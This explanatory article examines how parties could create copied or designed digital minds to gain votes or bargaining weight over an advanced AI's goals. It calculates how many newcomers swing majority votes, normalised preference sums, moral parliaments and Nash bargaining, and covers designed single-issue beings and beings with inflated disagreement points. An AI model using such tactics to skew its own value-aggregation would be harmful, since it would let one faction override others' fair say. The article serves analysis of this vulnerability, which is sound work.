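# Creating digital minds to gain votes or bargaining weight over an AI's goals

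## What is a created constituent, and where would its preferences count?

A created constituent is a real being, copied or designed, that somebody creates at least partly so that its preferences will count in a collective decision. The decision that worries people most is how to set the goals of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many proposals would have such a system serve some combination of what many parties want, and they mostly take the list of parties as given. But if minds can run on computers, a party that dislikes where the combined result is heading can copy or design more beings that agree with it.

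No one is known to have created digital minds to gain votes or bargaining weight over an AI's goals. The literature is mostly argument and thought experiment, and it assumes that a digital mind can have interests of its own. A digital mind is a mind running on computer hardware, whether a copy of a human brain or an artificial design. The assumption could be false, in which case the extra voters are only fake accounts, which are an old problem. But if some digital minds can have interests, refusing to count them may wrong them.

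### Why an AI's goals might come from many parties

In social choice ethics, an AI acts on the aggregate ethical views of a society. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) collects the reasons people give for this approach. The procedural reason is that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that programmers have no special right to decide for everybody. Baum quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were as smart as the AI. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Other designers would rather leave ethics to society than work it out themselves, and others expect a crowd to judge better than any one person. Baum points out that this last reason is in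 tension with the procedural one, because "better" needs a standard, and it would be circular to take that standard from the crowd.

The case for giving created minds a say depends on why people should have one. If everyone affected deserves a say, then a newly made person whom the AI will affect seems to deserve one too. If the reason is the wisdom of crowds, copies have a much weaker claim, because a thousand copies of one mind bring hardly more insight than the original.

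Baum argues that a designer has to make three choices about an AI's values. Standing is the choice of whose values to include. Measurement is how to find out what those values are, for example by holding a ballot, watching how people behave, or trying to work out what they would think after long reflection. Aggregation is how to combine the results into one view. If a self-driving car learns its driving style from its passengers, they have standing but the people who breathe its exhaust do not. The designer must also decide whether to give standing to children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), animals, future generations and AIs themselves. The designer cannot leave these choices to the AI, because somebody has to make them before the process can start. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

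Created constituents' preferences would count if the constituents had standing, meaning that the AI's rules included them among those whose values it follows. A rule such as "every person now alive counts" fixes who qualifies but not how many there will be. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, distinguishes tampering with the design of a social choice system from tampering with its implementation, where somebody leaves the rules alone and changes the world they apply to. In one of his examples, a country builds an advanced AI that gives standing to all living humans. Another country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills the first country's population, and the AI then follows the values of the survivors. Creating supporters would also tamper with implementation, by adding constituents instead of killing them. Baum adds that if AI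 systems ever get standing, a party could mass-produce them by copying software onto new hardware.

### Four ways of combining preferences

Suppose 60 people want outcome A, 40 want outcome B, and the B side can create new beings. In a vote, each constituent (any being whose preferences go into the decision) counts once, however strongly it feels, and the option with the most support wins. Here, A wins 60 to 40.

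Summing preferences takes their strength into account. The AI scores how much each constituent cares about each outcome, adds up the scores and picks the outcome with the highest total, so forty people who care desperately about B can outweigh sixty who mildly prefer A. This gives constituents a reason to exaggerate, and even if they don't, it is hard to say what would make one person's strong preference equal to another's. A designer may therefore normalise preferences, rescaling each party's so that nobody gains influence merely by having stronger ones.

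A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which moral views hold seats in proportion to their credibility, or groups of people hold seats in proportion to their numbers. The delegates bargain before they vote. A group with 40 of 100 seats would lose a straight vote against the other 60, but when there are many issues to decide, it can trade its votes on those it cares little about for support on those it cares about most.

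Nash bargaining chooses an agreement based on what each party gains, not on seats or ballots. Each party's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what that party would have if the talks failed. The Nash solution is the agreement that makes the product of the gains as large as possible. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so every party gains something as long as some deal would benefit them all.

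These methods differ in how much a side can gain by adding members. Twenty-one new B supporters are enough to change the result of the bare majority vote. In a bargain, the effect depends largely on whether the newcomers take part as separate parties.

### Sybils, converts and children

A created constituent is a real being, with a life that can go well or badly for it, that somebody made partly to add votes or bargaining weight. If a firm makes a million digital minds only to do bookkeeping, it may have added a million constituents, but they are not created constituents. They affect the tally just as much, but the purpose for which they were made bears on whether anybody did something wrong.

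In computer science, a sybil is a fake identity that lets one person act as several. No separate being is behind it, so removing it from the voter roll wrongs no one, and the only difficulty is finding it. Removing a created constituent takes away a real being's say. In practice, an official might struggle to tell the two apart. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 14% of socially interactive AI systems without subjective experience would falsely claim to have it. Their median estimate for the share of real digital minds that would deny having it was 11.5%. Even these low rates would mean many false claims and false denials in a large population.

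Persuasion changes a result without adding anybody. If the B side persuades eleven A supporters to switch, B wins by 51 to 49. Each of the eleven already existed, had their own views and could have said no. Baum (2024) defines manipulation broadly, as anything that shifts the social choice in the direction the actor wants. This includes ethics teaching and open argument, but he thinks this sort of manipulation is good and that a healthy democracy depends on it. The B side also cannot persuade more people than there are.

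Children are the closest ordinary example of created constituents. Governments have used fertility policy and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations, as Baum notes, and parents do pass on their politics. But children cost a great deal to raise and may well end up disagreeing with their families. Replies to *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong about democracy among copied minds, debated the comparison. One commenter remarked that parents are free to teach their children their values, but that the children then wait 18 years for a vote. Another answered that families already tend to vote alike, and that copied minds could shape their offspring far more precisely and would have much more to gain by it. That seems right, so creating digital minds differs from having children only in degree, in its speed, its cost, and how sure the maker can be of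 the result.

### Copying a mind and designing one

Copying duplicates an existing mind, including its memories, character and opinions, so a party that copies its own supporters knows what the copies will be like, at least at first. The original and all the copies descended from it form a copy clan. Its members may diverge as their experiences differ, though how fast is unknown. One reply to Armstrong suggested that people could build copied minds that don't diverge at all.

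A designed being is a mind that somebody builds from scratch or alters heavily, and whose preferences the maker has chosen. Copying can only multiply opinions that somebody already holds, but a designer can create new ones and decide how intense they are, which matters if the method of aggregation takes intensity into account. A party could also do both, by designing one convenient mind and then copying it a million times.

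Copying also makes it unclear how many beings there are. Caviola and Saad considered telling their respondents how to count digital minds but decided against it, partly because they struggled to find a suitable criterion. Respondents themselves raised difficult cases, such as several instances of one program running in parallel, memories that merge or disappear, minds that move between machines, and dormant copies that wake from time to time. Any "one mind, one vote" rule would have to specify how to count minds in these cases.

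### Where the idea came from

The worry grew out of speculation about copied human brains. The economist Robin Hanson worked out what an economy of such minds, which he calls "ems", might look like, and his work supplied the basic picture of a person as software that can be copied as needed. Armstrong then posted a list of features that people claim for democracy, including legitimacy, stability and one vote for each person, and asked which of them could survive among copies and which should. Some commenters were alarmed, and one predicted a solar system converted into copies of one man who really likes himself. A more careful commenter argued that if every instance gets a vote, the state has to restrict copying, but rich people who want copies will make them anyway. The result would be either a huge class of copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally suppresses.

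In 2015 the law professor Ryan Calo presented lawyers with the case of a machine that claims a right to reproduce by copying itself, and whose copies then ask for the vote. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argued for taking such claims seriously in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They reasoned that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect, so some possible AIs deserve similar consideration. The argument is valid, and its conclusion is deliberately weak, since it concerns possible AIs and does not establish that any existing AI deserves such consideration.

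Schwitzgebel and Garza also took up the objection that a being matters less if it can be duplicated. They reply that it should be possible to make an AI as unique and fragile as a human, which is enough to save their argument. They are less sure about AIs that can be duplicated. If a being splits into five nearly identical ones and one of them dies ten minutes later, that seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. This example concerns what is lost when a copy dies and does not settle how much say five living copies should have, though anyone who wants to give copies less say will find it suggestive.

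*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) added that mass-produced digital minds might have stronger claims to resources and influence than any human population has had. They could also come to outnumber humans because AIs can be created far faster, according to the online *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*. In 2024, Baum connected this idea to AI goals. Earlier writers on AI social choice had, with few exceptions, treated the population and its values as fixed, while Baum treated them as things an interested party could change.

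### How near this is

Some of what a party would need already exists. AI agents are programs in which a language model plans, acts and responds to the outcome in a loop, and copying them takes few resources. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that a developer can run many instances from one specification, each with its own context and behaving as a distinct entity. They also report that about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote.

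That figure comes from Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz, a security company, found the site's database open to anyone on the internet, with 88 registered agents for each listed owner. The ratio counts registrations, and anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. Humans could also post under an agent's name, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which takes the ratio from Wiz, adds that one account could control hundreds of agents at once without the site detecting it. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), human-written configuration files determine what the agents believe and how they respond, so they work more like directed personas than independent actors.

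Nobody has shown that any of these agents is a person. Reid and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute human-like understanding, intent or moral agency to the systems they describe. Moltbook therefore looks like a case of sybils, or something close to it, though it gives an idea of how quickly the number of participants grows when new ones are very easy to create and nobody checks them.

For real digital minds there are only forecasts. In Caviola and Saad's survey, conducted in February and March 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that somebody would create a digital mind by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. For later questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system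 created by 2040. The median respondent then expected digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a million humans within two years of the first, and of a billion within five. Welfare capacity measures how much good or harm could come to these minds, not how many there are, so a few minds with very large capacities could make up much of the total. Opinions varied widely, and the mean time to reach a billion was 89 years even without the respondents who answered "never".

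The same survey also covered rights ten years after the first digital mind. The median respondent gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would be demanding civil rights, which in the survey included the right to vote. The median respondent expected 30% of citizens to favour civil rights for them, and only a tenth of those who answered expected a majority to. The survey had no separate question on voting. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds likely or important, which limits how far the estimates can be trusted.

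Baum found in 2024 that few AI systems in operation took their values from a formal tally of anybody's preferences, and that those few were mainly for research. Baum also found that most of the work on building such systems had dealt with the simpler task of learning a single individual's values. There were therefore few systems in which an AI's own preferences could have counted, at least up to then. As far as Caviola and Saad knew in 2025, no government had a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

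## How many new beings does it take to swing a vote, a sum of preferences or a moral parliament?

In the 60-40 example, 60 people want outcome A and 40 want outcome B. The number of new beings B's supporters need to create depends on how the AI combines preferences and, under some methods, on what kind of beings they create. The numbers below are calculated for this imaginary electorate and assume that only B's supporters can create new beings.

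### Majority votes and lotteries

Under majority rule, if A has 60 votes and B has 40, B can tie by creating 20 supporters and win 61 to 60 by creating 21. In general, the losing side needs one more new being than the margin it lost by. Among 100 million voters, overturning a 60-40 split would take just over 20 million newcomers, and overturning a 51-49 split would take just over 2 million. A higher threshold requires more newcomers. In the 100-voter example, B would have to create 80 beings to reach two-thirds of the votes and 500 to reach nine-tenths.

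Creating even millions of digital minds might be possible. Shulman and Bostrom think digital populations could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as human populations do in centuries, as long as somebody can pay for the hardware.

The figure of 21 holds only if every newcomer votes as its maker intended. If a fraction f of the k newcomers change sides, B needs k(1 − 2f) to be more than 20, because each defector takes a vote from B and adds one to A. If a quarter defect, B needs more than 40 new beings, and if half defect, no number is enough. Copies also share weaknesses. Baum warns that one cyberattack might change the values of a whole batch of mass-produced minds. If such an attack turned B's 21 copies to A's side, A would win by 81 to 40.

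In a lottery weighted by votes, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so there is no threshold. With k newcomers, B's chance is (40 + k)/(100 + k). It starts at 40%, reaches 50% with 20 newcomers and 90% with 500, and never reaches 100%. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour this rule, which they call proportional chances voting, partly because it stops a bare majority from getting its way every time. However, it also rewards small efforts. A party that can create only ten copies gains nothing from them under majority rule, but in the lottery they raise its chance from 40% to about 45%.

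### Whether the maker gains anything

So far the B side has cared about outcome B itself. Suppose instead that the AI divides a fixed stock of resources equally among its constituents, and that everyone wants as much as possible for themselves. Each of the 100 people gets 1/100. If one of them makes k copies of herself, her share falls to 1/(100 + k), so 21 copies would take her from 1% to about 0.8%. The copies don't help her because her goal, "I want to be rich", is indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. Each copy would want the resources for itself and so compete with her.

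Copying herself helps her if she cares about something that her copies also care about. If she cares about her copy clan, its share rises from 1/100 to 22/121, or about 18%. If she cares about a cause, such as outcome B, every copy supports it too. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that AIs with non-indexical goals can simply be copied to produce a population of agents with the same motivations. They conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies will have to either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

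A selfish maker could also design beings that want *her* to be rich. They would hand over their shares, and she would end up with the 22/121. This takes much finer control over a mind's motives than copying does, but Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to engineer and inspect AIs' motives well enough to have highly loyal agents.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that digital minds can claim on the same terms as humans. If the digital population grows quickly, the equal payment has to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much lower amount needed to run a digital mind. A biological human who copied herself without limit could therefore win every vote but be unable to live on her own payment.

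### Adding up strengths of preference

From here on, everyone on the B side, old or new, cares about outcome B for its own sake. If the AI adds up strengths of preference and each of the 100 people has a preference of strength 1, A leads by 60 to 40. Adding one new being with a preference of strength 21 for B puts B ahead by 61 to 60. If the maker can choose the strength, one being is always enough, however large the electorate. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar being, the "utility monster", which gains so much more from any sacrifice than others lose by it that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

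But it is hard to say what a strength of 21 would mean. In standard decision theory, a utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's choices, including its choices between gambles. Multiplying them all by 21 changes none of the choices. The theory therefore defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, and comparing two agents requires a further assumption. People make such comparisons all the time, perhaps by looking at how someone feels. But an AI that judged strength by signs of feeling would give B's designers a reason to build a being with very intense feelings.

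Normalisation is meant to deal with this. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) study ways of putting different utility functions on one scale. They focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but regard comparisons between individuals as formally the same problem. Range normalisation rescales each party's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for everyone. Variance normalisation rescales them so that everyone's scores have the same variance, which is their average squared distance from their mean. MacAskill et al. judge these methods by a principle of "equal say" and tentatively conclude that variance normalisation satisfies it best.

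When A and B are the only options, both methods turn the sum into a headcount. Rescaling gives everyone's preference between them the same weight, so the being with the enormous preference counts no more than anyone else, and B again needs 21 newcomers.

### Beings built to care about one issue

An AI's goals would cover many questions. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no issues, including the choice between A and B, which gives 1,024 possible packages of decisions. An ordinary person cares equally about all ten issues and gives a package one point for each issue that goes her way, so her scores run from 0 to 10. Supporters of B design a being that cares only about the choice between A and B, and gives a package 1 point if B wins and 0 if A wins.

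Range normalisation rescales each individual's scores so that the gap between best and worst is 1. The ordinary person's scores shrink tenfold, so winning any one issue is worth 0.1 to her. The designed being's scores already run from 0 to 1, so B's victory is worth 1 to it, giving it ten times her weight on this issue. A's lead of 20 people is worth 20 × 0.1 = 2, so two designed beings produce a tie and three win it for B.

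Variance normalisation divides each party's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If all 1,024 packages have equal weight, an issue worth one point puts the score half a point above or below its mean, so it contributes a variance of ½ × ½ = 0.25. The variances of independent issues add up, giving 2.5 for the ordinary person and 0.25 for the designed being. Their standard deviations are about 1.58 and 0.5. One issue is then worth 1/1.58, or about 0.63, to the ordinary person and 1/0.5 = 2 to the designed being, a ratio of √10, or about 3.2. A's lead is now worth about 12.6. Six designed beings add only 12, so B needs seven.

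The square root comes from the geometry behind one of the arguments for variance normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues picture a party's scores as a point in space and measure its say by the point's distance from complete indifference. If each issue is a direction at right angles to the others, a party that cares equally about ten issues is only √10, or about 3.2, times as far from indifference as a party that cares that much about one. Normalisation gives every party the same distance, so the ten-issue party gets about a third as much say on each issue as the single-issue party gets on its one. The designed being therefore has no more say in total than anyone else, but all of it falls on the issue that its maker wants to win.

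The B side could also design beings that care equally about several of the ten issues. If each being cares about m of the issues, and A leads by 60 to 40 on every issue, B needs more than 20 × m/10 beings under range normalisation and more than 20 × √(m/10) under variance normalisation.

| Issues each designed being cares about | Beings needed, range | Beings needed, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
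| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 21 | 21 |

A party that wants to win on every issue therefore gains nothing by narrowing the interests of the digital minds it creates, and might as well copy its own members. Designing minds with narrow interests helps a party that cares strongly about a single issue.

Creating designed beings is more effective when there are more issues. A single designed being is enough with more than 20 issues under range normalisation, or more than 400 under variance normalisation. An AI with wide powers could easily face that many. But the advantage shrinks if ordinary people already care more about A against B than about other issues. If they care three times as much about it as about each of the other nine, B needs 6 designed beings under range normalisation and 15 under variance normalisation. The figures of 3 and 7 therefore depend a good deal on the assumption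 that people spread their concern evenly.

One of MacAskill and colleagues' objections to range normalisation also applies to created voters, which they do not discuss. They imagine Sophie, who gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% to an absolutist view that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist view sorts nearly all actions into two categories, permitted and forbidden, so range normalisation makes this one lie as bad on that view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would then have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. A single-issue being also sorts options into two categories. Variance normalisation reduces its advantage without removing it. MacAskill and colleagues also consider equalising the average distance from the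 median option. In the ten-issue case, this gives the being about 2.5 times an ordinary person's force, so B would need nine such beings.

The designer of the AI could block the manoeuvre by normalising each issue separately. Every issue has only two options, so everyone who cares about an issue at all would count equally on it, and B would again need 21. MacAskill and colleagues call this narrow normalisation and argue against it. It can lead to cycles, in which the AI picks the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. It also ignores that one decision can matter more to someone than another, which was the reason for adding up strengths of preference. It seems hard to block the manoeuvre without this second problem, because any method that lets people put more weight on what they care about most will also let a designed being put all of its weight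 on one issue.

Existing people could get the same advantage by lying. If the forty B supporters all claimed to care only about B, they would win under either method without creating anybody, at least until the A side did the same. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about joint work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and does not let one party dictate is vulnerable to lying. An AI that could see what people really want would prevent this, but it would not rule out designed beings, because they really do care about only one thing.

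The cheapest such being to build might hardly be a mind. Shulman and Bostrom complain that methods based only on the structure of preferences ignore psychological complexity, so a digital thermostat might get as much weight as a complex mind. A thermostat also has only one issue, so normalisation would put all of its weight there. If the rules on standing let in very simple systems, the B side could gain weight cheaply by building them.

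### Seats in a moral parliament

The moral parliament began as a device for one person who is unsure what is right. Bostrom (2009) sketched it informally, as a metaphor he did not think was exactly correct, and Newberry and Ord developed it further. In the simplest case, each moral theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of the decider's credence in it. The delegates bargain, and then each casts one vote on each motion. They believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord add this deception to give delegates a reason to seek the support of small minorities, without the risk of a lottery picking an option that hardly anyone supports. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but because these delegates are imaginary, the decider can stipulate that they don't.

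The largest group of delegates in a moral parliament does not always get its way. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts other vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% to an absolute prohibition on pork. The 40 delegates for human welfare want the pie, and the other 60 strongly oppose it. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but has no strong opponents. If compromises like this are available, extra delegates may get a group a better compromise well before they give it a majority.

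If groups of people hold seats in proportion to their numbers, the B side can win control of the parliament by adding newcomers, just as it can win an election. With k newcomers, its share of the seats is (40 + k)/(100 + k), the same as its chance in the lottery, so 20 newcomers give it half the seats and 21 give it a majority.

Single-issue beings would do better than copies here too, because they have spare votes to trade. Suppose again that there are ten issues and that the ordinary delegates care equally about all of them. A designed delegate cares about only one issue, so it can trade away its other nine votes. If A's delegates will trade one vote on A against B for two votes on other issues, each designed delegate can get four of their votes. Three designed delegates would add three votes of their own and move twelve from A to B, so B would win 55 to 48. Even if it took nine votes to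 get one, seven designed delegates would be enough for B to win 54 to 53. A's delegates could prevent this by agreeing not to trade, but each would be tempted to break the agreement as long as B did not look close to winning.

Putting each issue to a separate parliament would end the trading, but Newberry and Ord point out that delegates could then no longer give way on a matter of little importance to them in return for support on one of great importance. As a result, the decider might make a series of choices that is worse, by every theory's standards, than some other series. Putting every decision to the parliament at once avoids this, but they admit that this would be too complex to be of much practical use.

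Seats based on a single decider's credence in each moral theory are much harder to capture. Creating a million people who believe a theory does not make it more likely to be true, so a sensible decider would give it no more seats. But the original 100 people's numbers do not count either. Their views matter only as far as the decider finds them plausible, so this kind of parliament does little for anyone who wanted an AI to take its goals from many parties because people deserve a say in what affects them.

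The protection also fails if credence follows the number of believers. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) proposes describing moral disagreement in society with a small number of classes of people, each with its own moral preferences, and using the result to represent moral uncertainty in AI systems. If an AI's credence in each class's morality followed the size of the class, and the population it studied included created constituents, B could raise the AI's credence in its morality by adding members. A more careful decider would ask why people hold their views, since a view that a being was designed to hold is evidence only of what its designer wanted.

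The remaining option is to multiply theories instead of believers. Newberry and Ord discuss a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the view that one should pursue only one's own interests. If she divides her utilitarian credence equally among ten variants, each gets 9%, and she would switch to egoism if she followed only the theory with the most credence. In the parliament, the division makes no difference when the variants agree on the matter at hand, because nine delegates for each variant cast the same 90 votes as 90 delegates for utilitarianism.

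Splitting a theory into variants does win seats if the decider allocates them carelessly. Someone who gave equal credence to every theory on a list would give A and B half the seats each, but if B's advocates listed ten variants of their view, B would get ten-elevenths. Guaranteeing every theory at least one seat in a house of 100 would have a similar effect, because advocates of a view with 1% credence could split it into ten variants and get ten seats. Newberry and Ord would avoid this by enlarging the parliament until every theory's share was a whole number of seats, so ten variants with 0.1% credence each would get ten seats out of 1,000, which is still 1%.

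## How much does a side gain in Nash bargaining by adding parties?

In Nash bargaining there is no vote to fall back on. Every party has to agree, and any one of them can end the talks by refusing. John Nash proposed his solution for two parties in 1950, and Ray and Vohra (2025) note that it extends easily to any number. Suppose that party *i* would get utility dᵢ if the talks failed and uᵢ under some agreement. Among the agreements that leave nobody worse off than no deal, the Nash solution picks the one that maximises

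(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Nash derived this from four axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states roughly as follows:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement would make one party better off without hurting another.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
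- Contraction independence: if some of the agreements that the parties passed over become impossible, they keep the one they chose.

The proof for two parties starts by rescaling utilities, which scale invariance allows, so that failing to agree is worth 0 to each party and the Nash agreement is worth 1 to each. The two utilities then add up to at most 2 in every possible agreement. If every pair of utilities adding up to at most 2 were possible, the parties' positions would be identical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would give each of them 1. Fewer agreements are actually possible, but they include the one worth 1 to each, so by contraction independence the parties still choose it.

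Contraction independence is the most disputed axiom. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Nash had misgivings about it. Critics objected that when the set of possible agreements shrinks, the lost agreements may be mostly ones that favoured one party, which then seems to deserve a worse deal.

### Sixty against forty

To apply this to the 60-40 example, suppose that A and B are two projects and that the AI can divide its resources between them. B gets a share x and A gets 1 − x. Each B supporter gains x, each A supporter gains 1 − x, and nobody gains anything without a deal. The product of the gains is (1 − x)⁶⁰ × x⁴⁰, and maximising it is the same as maximising its logarithm,

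60 ln(1 − x) + 40 ln x.

At the maximum, 40/x = 60/(1 − x), so x = 0.4 and B gets 40% of the resources. If the AI had to choose A or B outright, the parties could agree on a lottery that gave B a 40% chance of winning.

If B's side creates k more supporters, B's share rises from 40/100 to (40 + k)/(100 + k), the same as its chance of winning a lottery weighted by votes.

| New B supporters | B's share | Gain from one more, in percentage points |
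|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.59 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 500 | 90% | 0.02 |

The first copy is worth the most and each further copy adds less. As in the lottery, even a few copies are worth making.

Disloyal newcomers also hurt B less than they would in a vote. If half of B's 100 newcomers defect to A, B ends up with 90 supporters out of 200, and its share still rises from 40% to 45%. Newcomers raise B's share as long as more than 40% of them stay loyal, because B has the support of 40% of the existing population.

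### Copies as bargaining weight

Some negotiators want to give parties unequal influence, perhaps because one party represents more people. They can do this by dropping the symmetry axiom. The solution then maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's Nash weight, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power. If two parties have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the solution maximises (1 − x)^0.6 × x^0.4, where x is the second party's share, and the second party gets 40%.

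Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing these asymmetric solutions in 1972. Kalai (1977) showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that they are exactly the solutions produced by replicating the players and applying the ordinary symmetric rule. Suppose there are three copies of one player and two of the other, and each copy gains whatever its original gains. The symmetric rule maximizes the product of all five gains, which includes the first player's gain three times and the second's twice. It therefore selects the same agreement as the asymmetric solution that gives the two original players weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

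Kalai studied unequal bargaining weights, not created minds, but his result implies that making copies has the same effect as raising a side's weight. If B's negotiators asked for a treaty clause raising their weight from 0.4 to 0.7, A's would presumably refuse or want a great deal in return. B's side can get the same result by making 100 copies, and it needs nobody's consent if the rules count every being as a party.

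Harsanyi noticed the same effect in reverse, that parties can lose by merging. Suppose three parties divide a prize and none of them gets anything unless all three agree. Each gets a third. If two of them merge into one bargainer, the pair gets half, down from the two-thirds they got separately. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually expect to gain strength by joining forces. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extend the Nash solution to bargaining between groups and find that forming a coalition doesn't pay in "pure" bargaining, where only an agreement among everyone produces anything. It can pay when smaller groups have something to gain on their own. That case is less settled, and Ray and Vohra say there is no widely applicable account of how a group would divide a surplus when coalitions within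 it have outside options.

A party that can copy itself can use the Harsanyi paradox in reverse and gain by becoming several bargainers. If two parties have half each and one of them becomes two, its side gets two-thirds. An obvious remedy is to treat all copies of one mind as a single bargainer, but whether this works depends on whether the copies keep separate rights to make proposals. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, examines the explanation that a merged group loses because its members give up those separate rights. He models negotiations in which a group's chance of making the proposal is proportional to its size. In one example, two players get about 1.14 each when they bargain separately. If they join forces, each gets about 1.13 if they share one right to propose and about 1.17 if each keeps their own. A rule that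 counted the copies as one bargainer but let each of them make proposals would therefore leave them much of their advantage.

### What a designer can add

Copies only add to the number of parties. Choosing a new being's preferences might gain a side more, but the simplest method, making those preferences stronger, doesn't work. When the AI added up strengths of preference, one being that cared 21 times as much as anyone else was enough to win. In Nash bargaining, caring 21 times as much multiplies the product for every possible agreement by 21, so the best agreement stays the same. Because of this scale invariance, the AI doesn't need to normalise strengths of preference.

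Changing the disagreement point is much more effective. Suppose that one A supporter and one B supporter are bargaining, so that each would normally get half. The B side replaces its bargainer with a being that likes the status quo so much that it values having no deal at 0.4, the same as a 40% share for B. If B's share is x, the being's gain from a deal is now x − 0.4, and the Nash solution maximises (1 − x)(x − 0.4). The maximum is halfway between 0.4 and 1, so B gets 0.7.

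Like the single-issue beings, this one really has the preferences it reports, so an AI that could detect lies would still give B the 0.7. The AI's designer could stipulate what happens if talks fail, but B's side could then build a being that likes that outcome.

A being like this can have a large effect even among many parties. If the B side adds just one to its 40 ordinary supporters, B's share rises from 40% to about 45%, which would otherwise take nine ordinary copies. If the new being values having no deal at 0.9, B gets slightly more than 90%, which would otherwise take 500 ordinary copies. The Nash solution never leaves a party worse off than it would be without a deal, so a single being can set a minimum for B's share in a deal among all 101 parties.

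If the being prefers no deal to anything the others could offer, there is no agreement and everybody gets the disagreement outcome, so a party that wants the talks to fail needs only one such being. Two sides could also cause this by accident. If A's side builds a being that accepts only deals that give A more than 60%, and B's side builds one that accepts only deals that give B more than 50%, no division satisfies both, even though all 100 of the original people would have preferred a deal.

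A party also does better in two-party Nash bargaining when its opponent is more risk-averse, as Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. A risk-averse party values the first part of a prize highly and the rest much less, so it gives up the rest fairly easily to avoid ending with nothing. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a country that wants to join it are negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both are risk-neutral, they settle on 1/2. If the country becomes risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, they settle on 1/3.

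A designer would therefore want negotiators who are less risk-averse. Suppose that all 100 ordinary people are risk-averse in the same way as the country, with utilities equal to the square root of their side's share. Every exponent halves, and B still gets 40%. If B's side now adds risk-neutral beings, each counts as much as two ordinary people, so B reaches 50% with 10 newcomers instead of 20, and 70% with 50 instead of 100. Beings that enjoy gambling would give B no further advantage if everyone else is risk-neutral and lotteries are allowed, because the parties would agree on an all-or-nothing draw, in which a gambler counts the same as a risk-neutral being.

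Whether risk aversion helps or hurts a bargainer depends on the theory of choice. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) re-examines the result under Yaari's dual theory, a rival to the expected utility theory that Nash used. Under the dual theory, risk aversion either makes no difference or helps the risk-averse party, so B's side would want risk-averse negotiators. If the AI's rules are public, the maker can read them before choosing how risk-averse to make the negotiators.

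Under Nash's assumptions, a party gets more if it is less risk-averse, so the existing people have a reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than they are. Kıbrıs cites a 1979 result by Crawford and Varian that each party does best by claiming the least risk-averse utility function consistent with its known preferences.

### Gaining from other people's creations

Most B supporters in these examples don't create anybody, but they still benefit when someone else creates 100 newcomers, because B's share rises from 40% to 70%. They therefore have a reason to tolerate the copying, pay for it or oppose laws against it.

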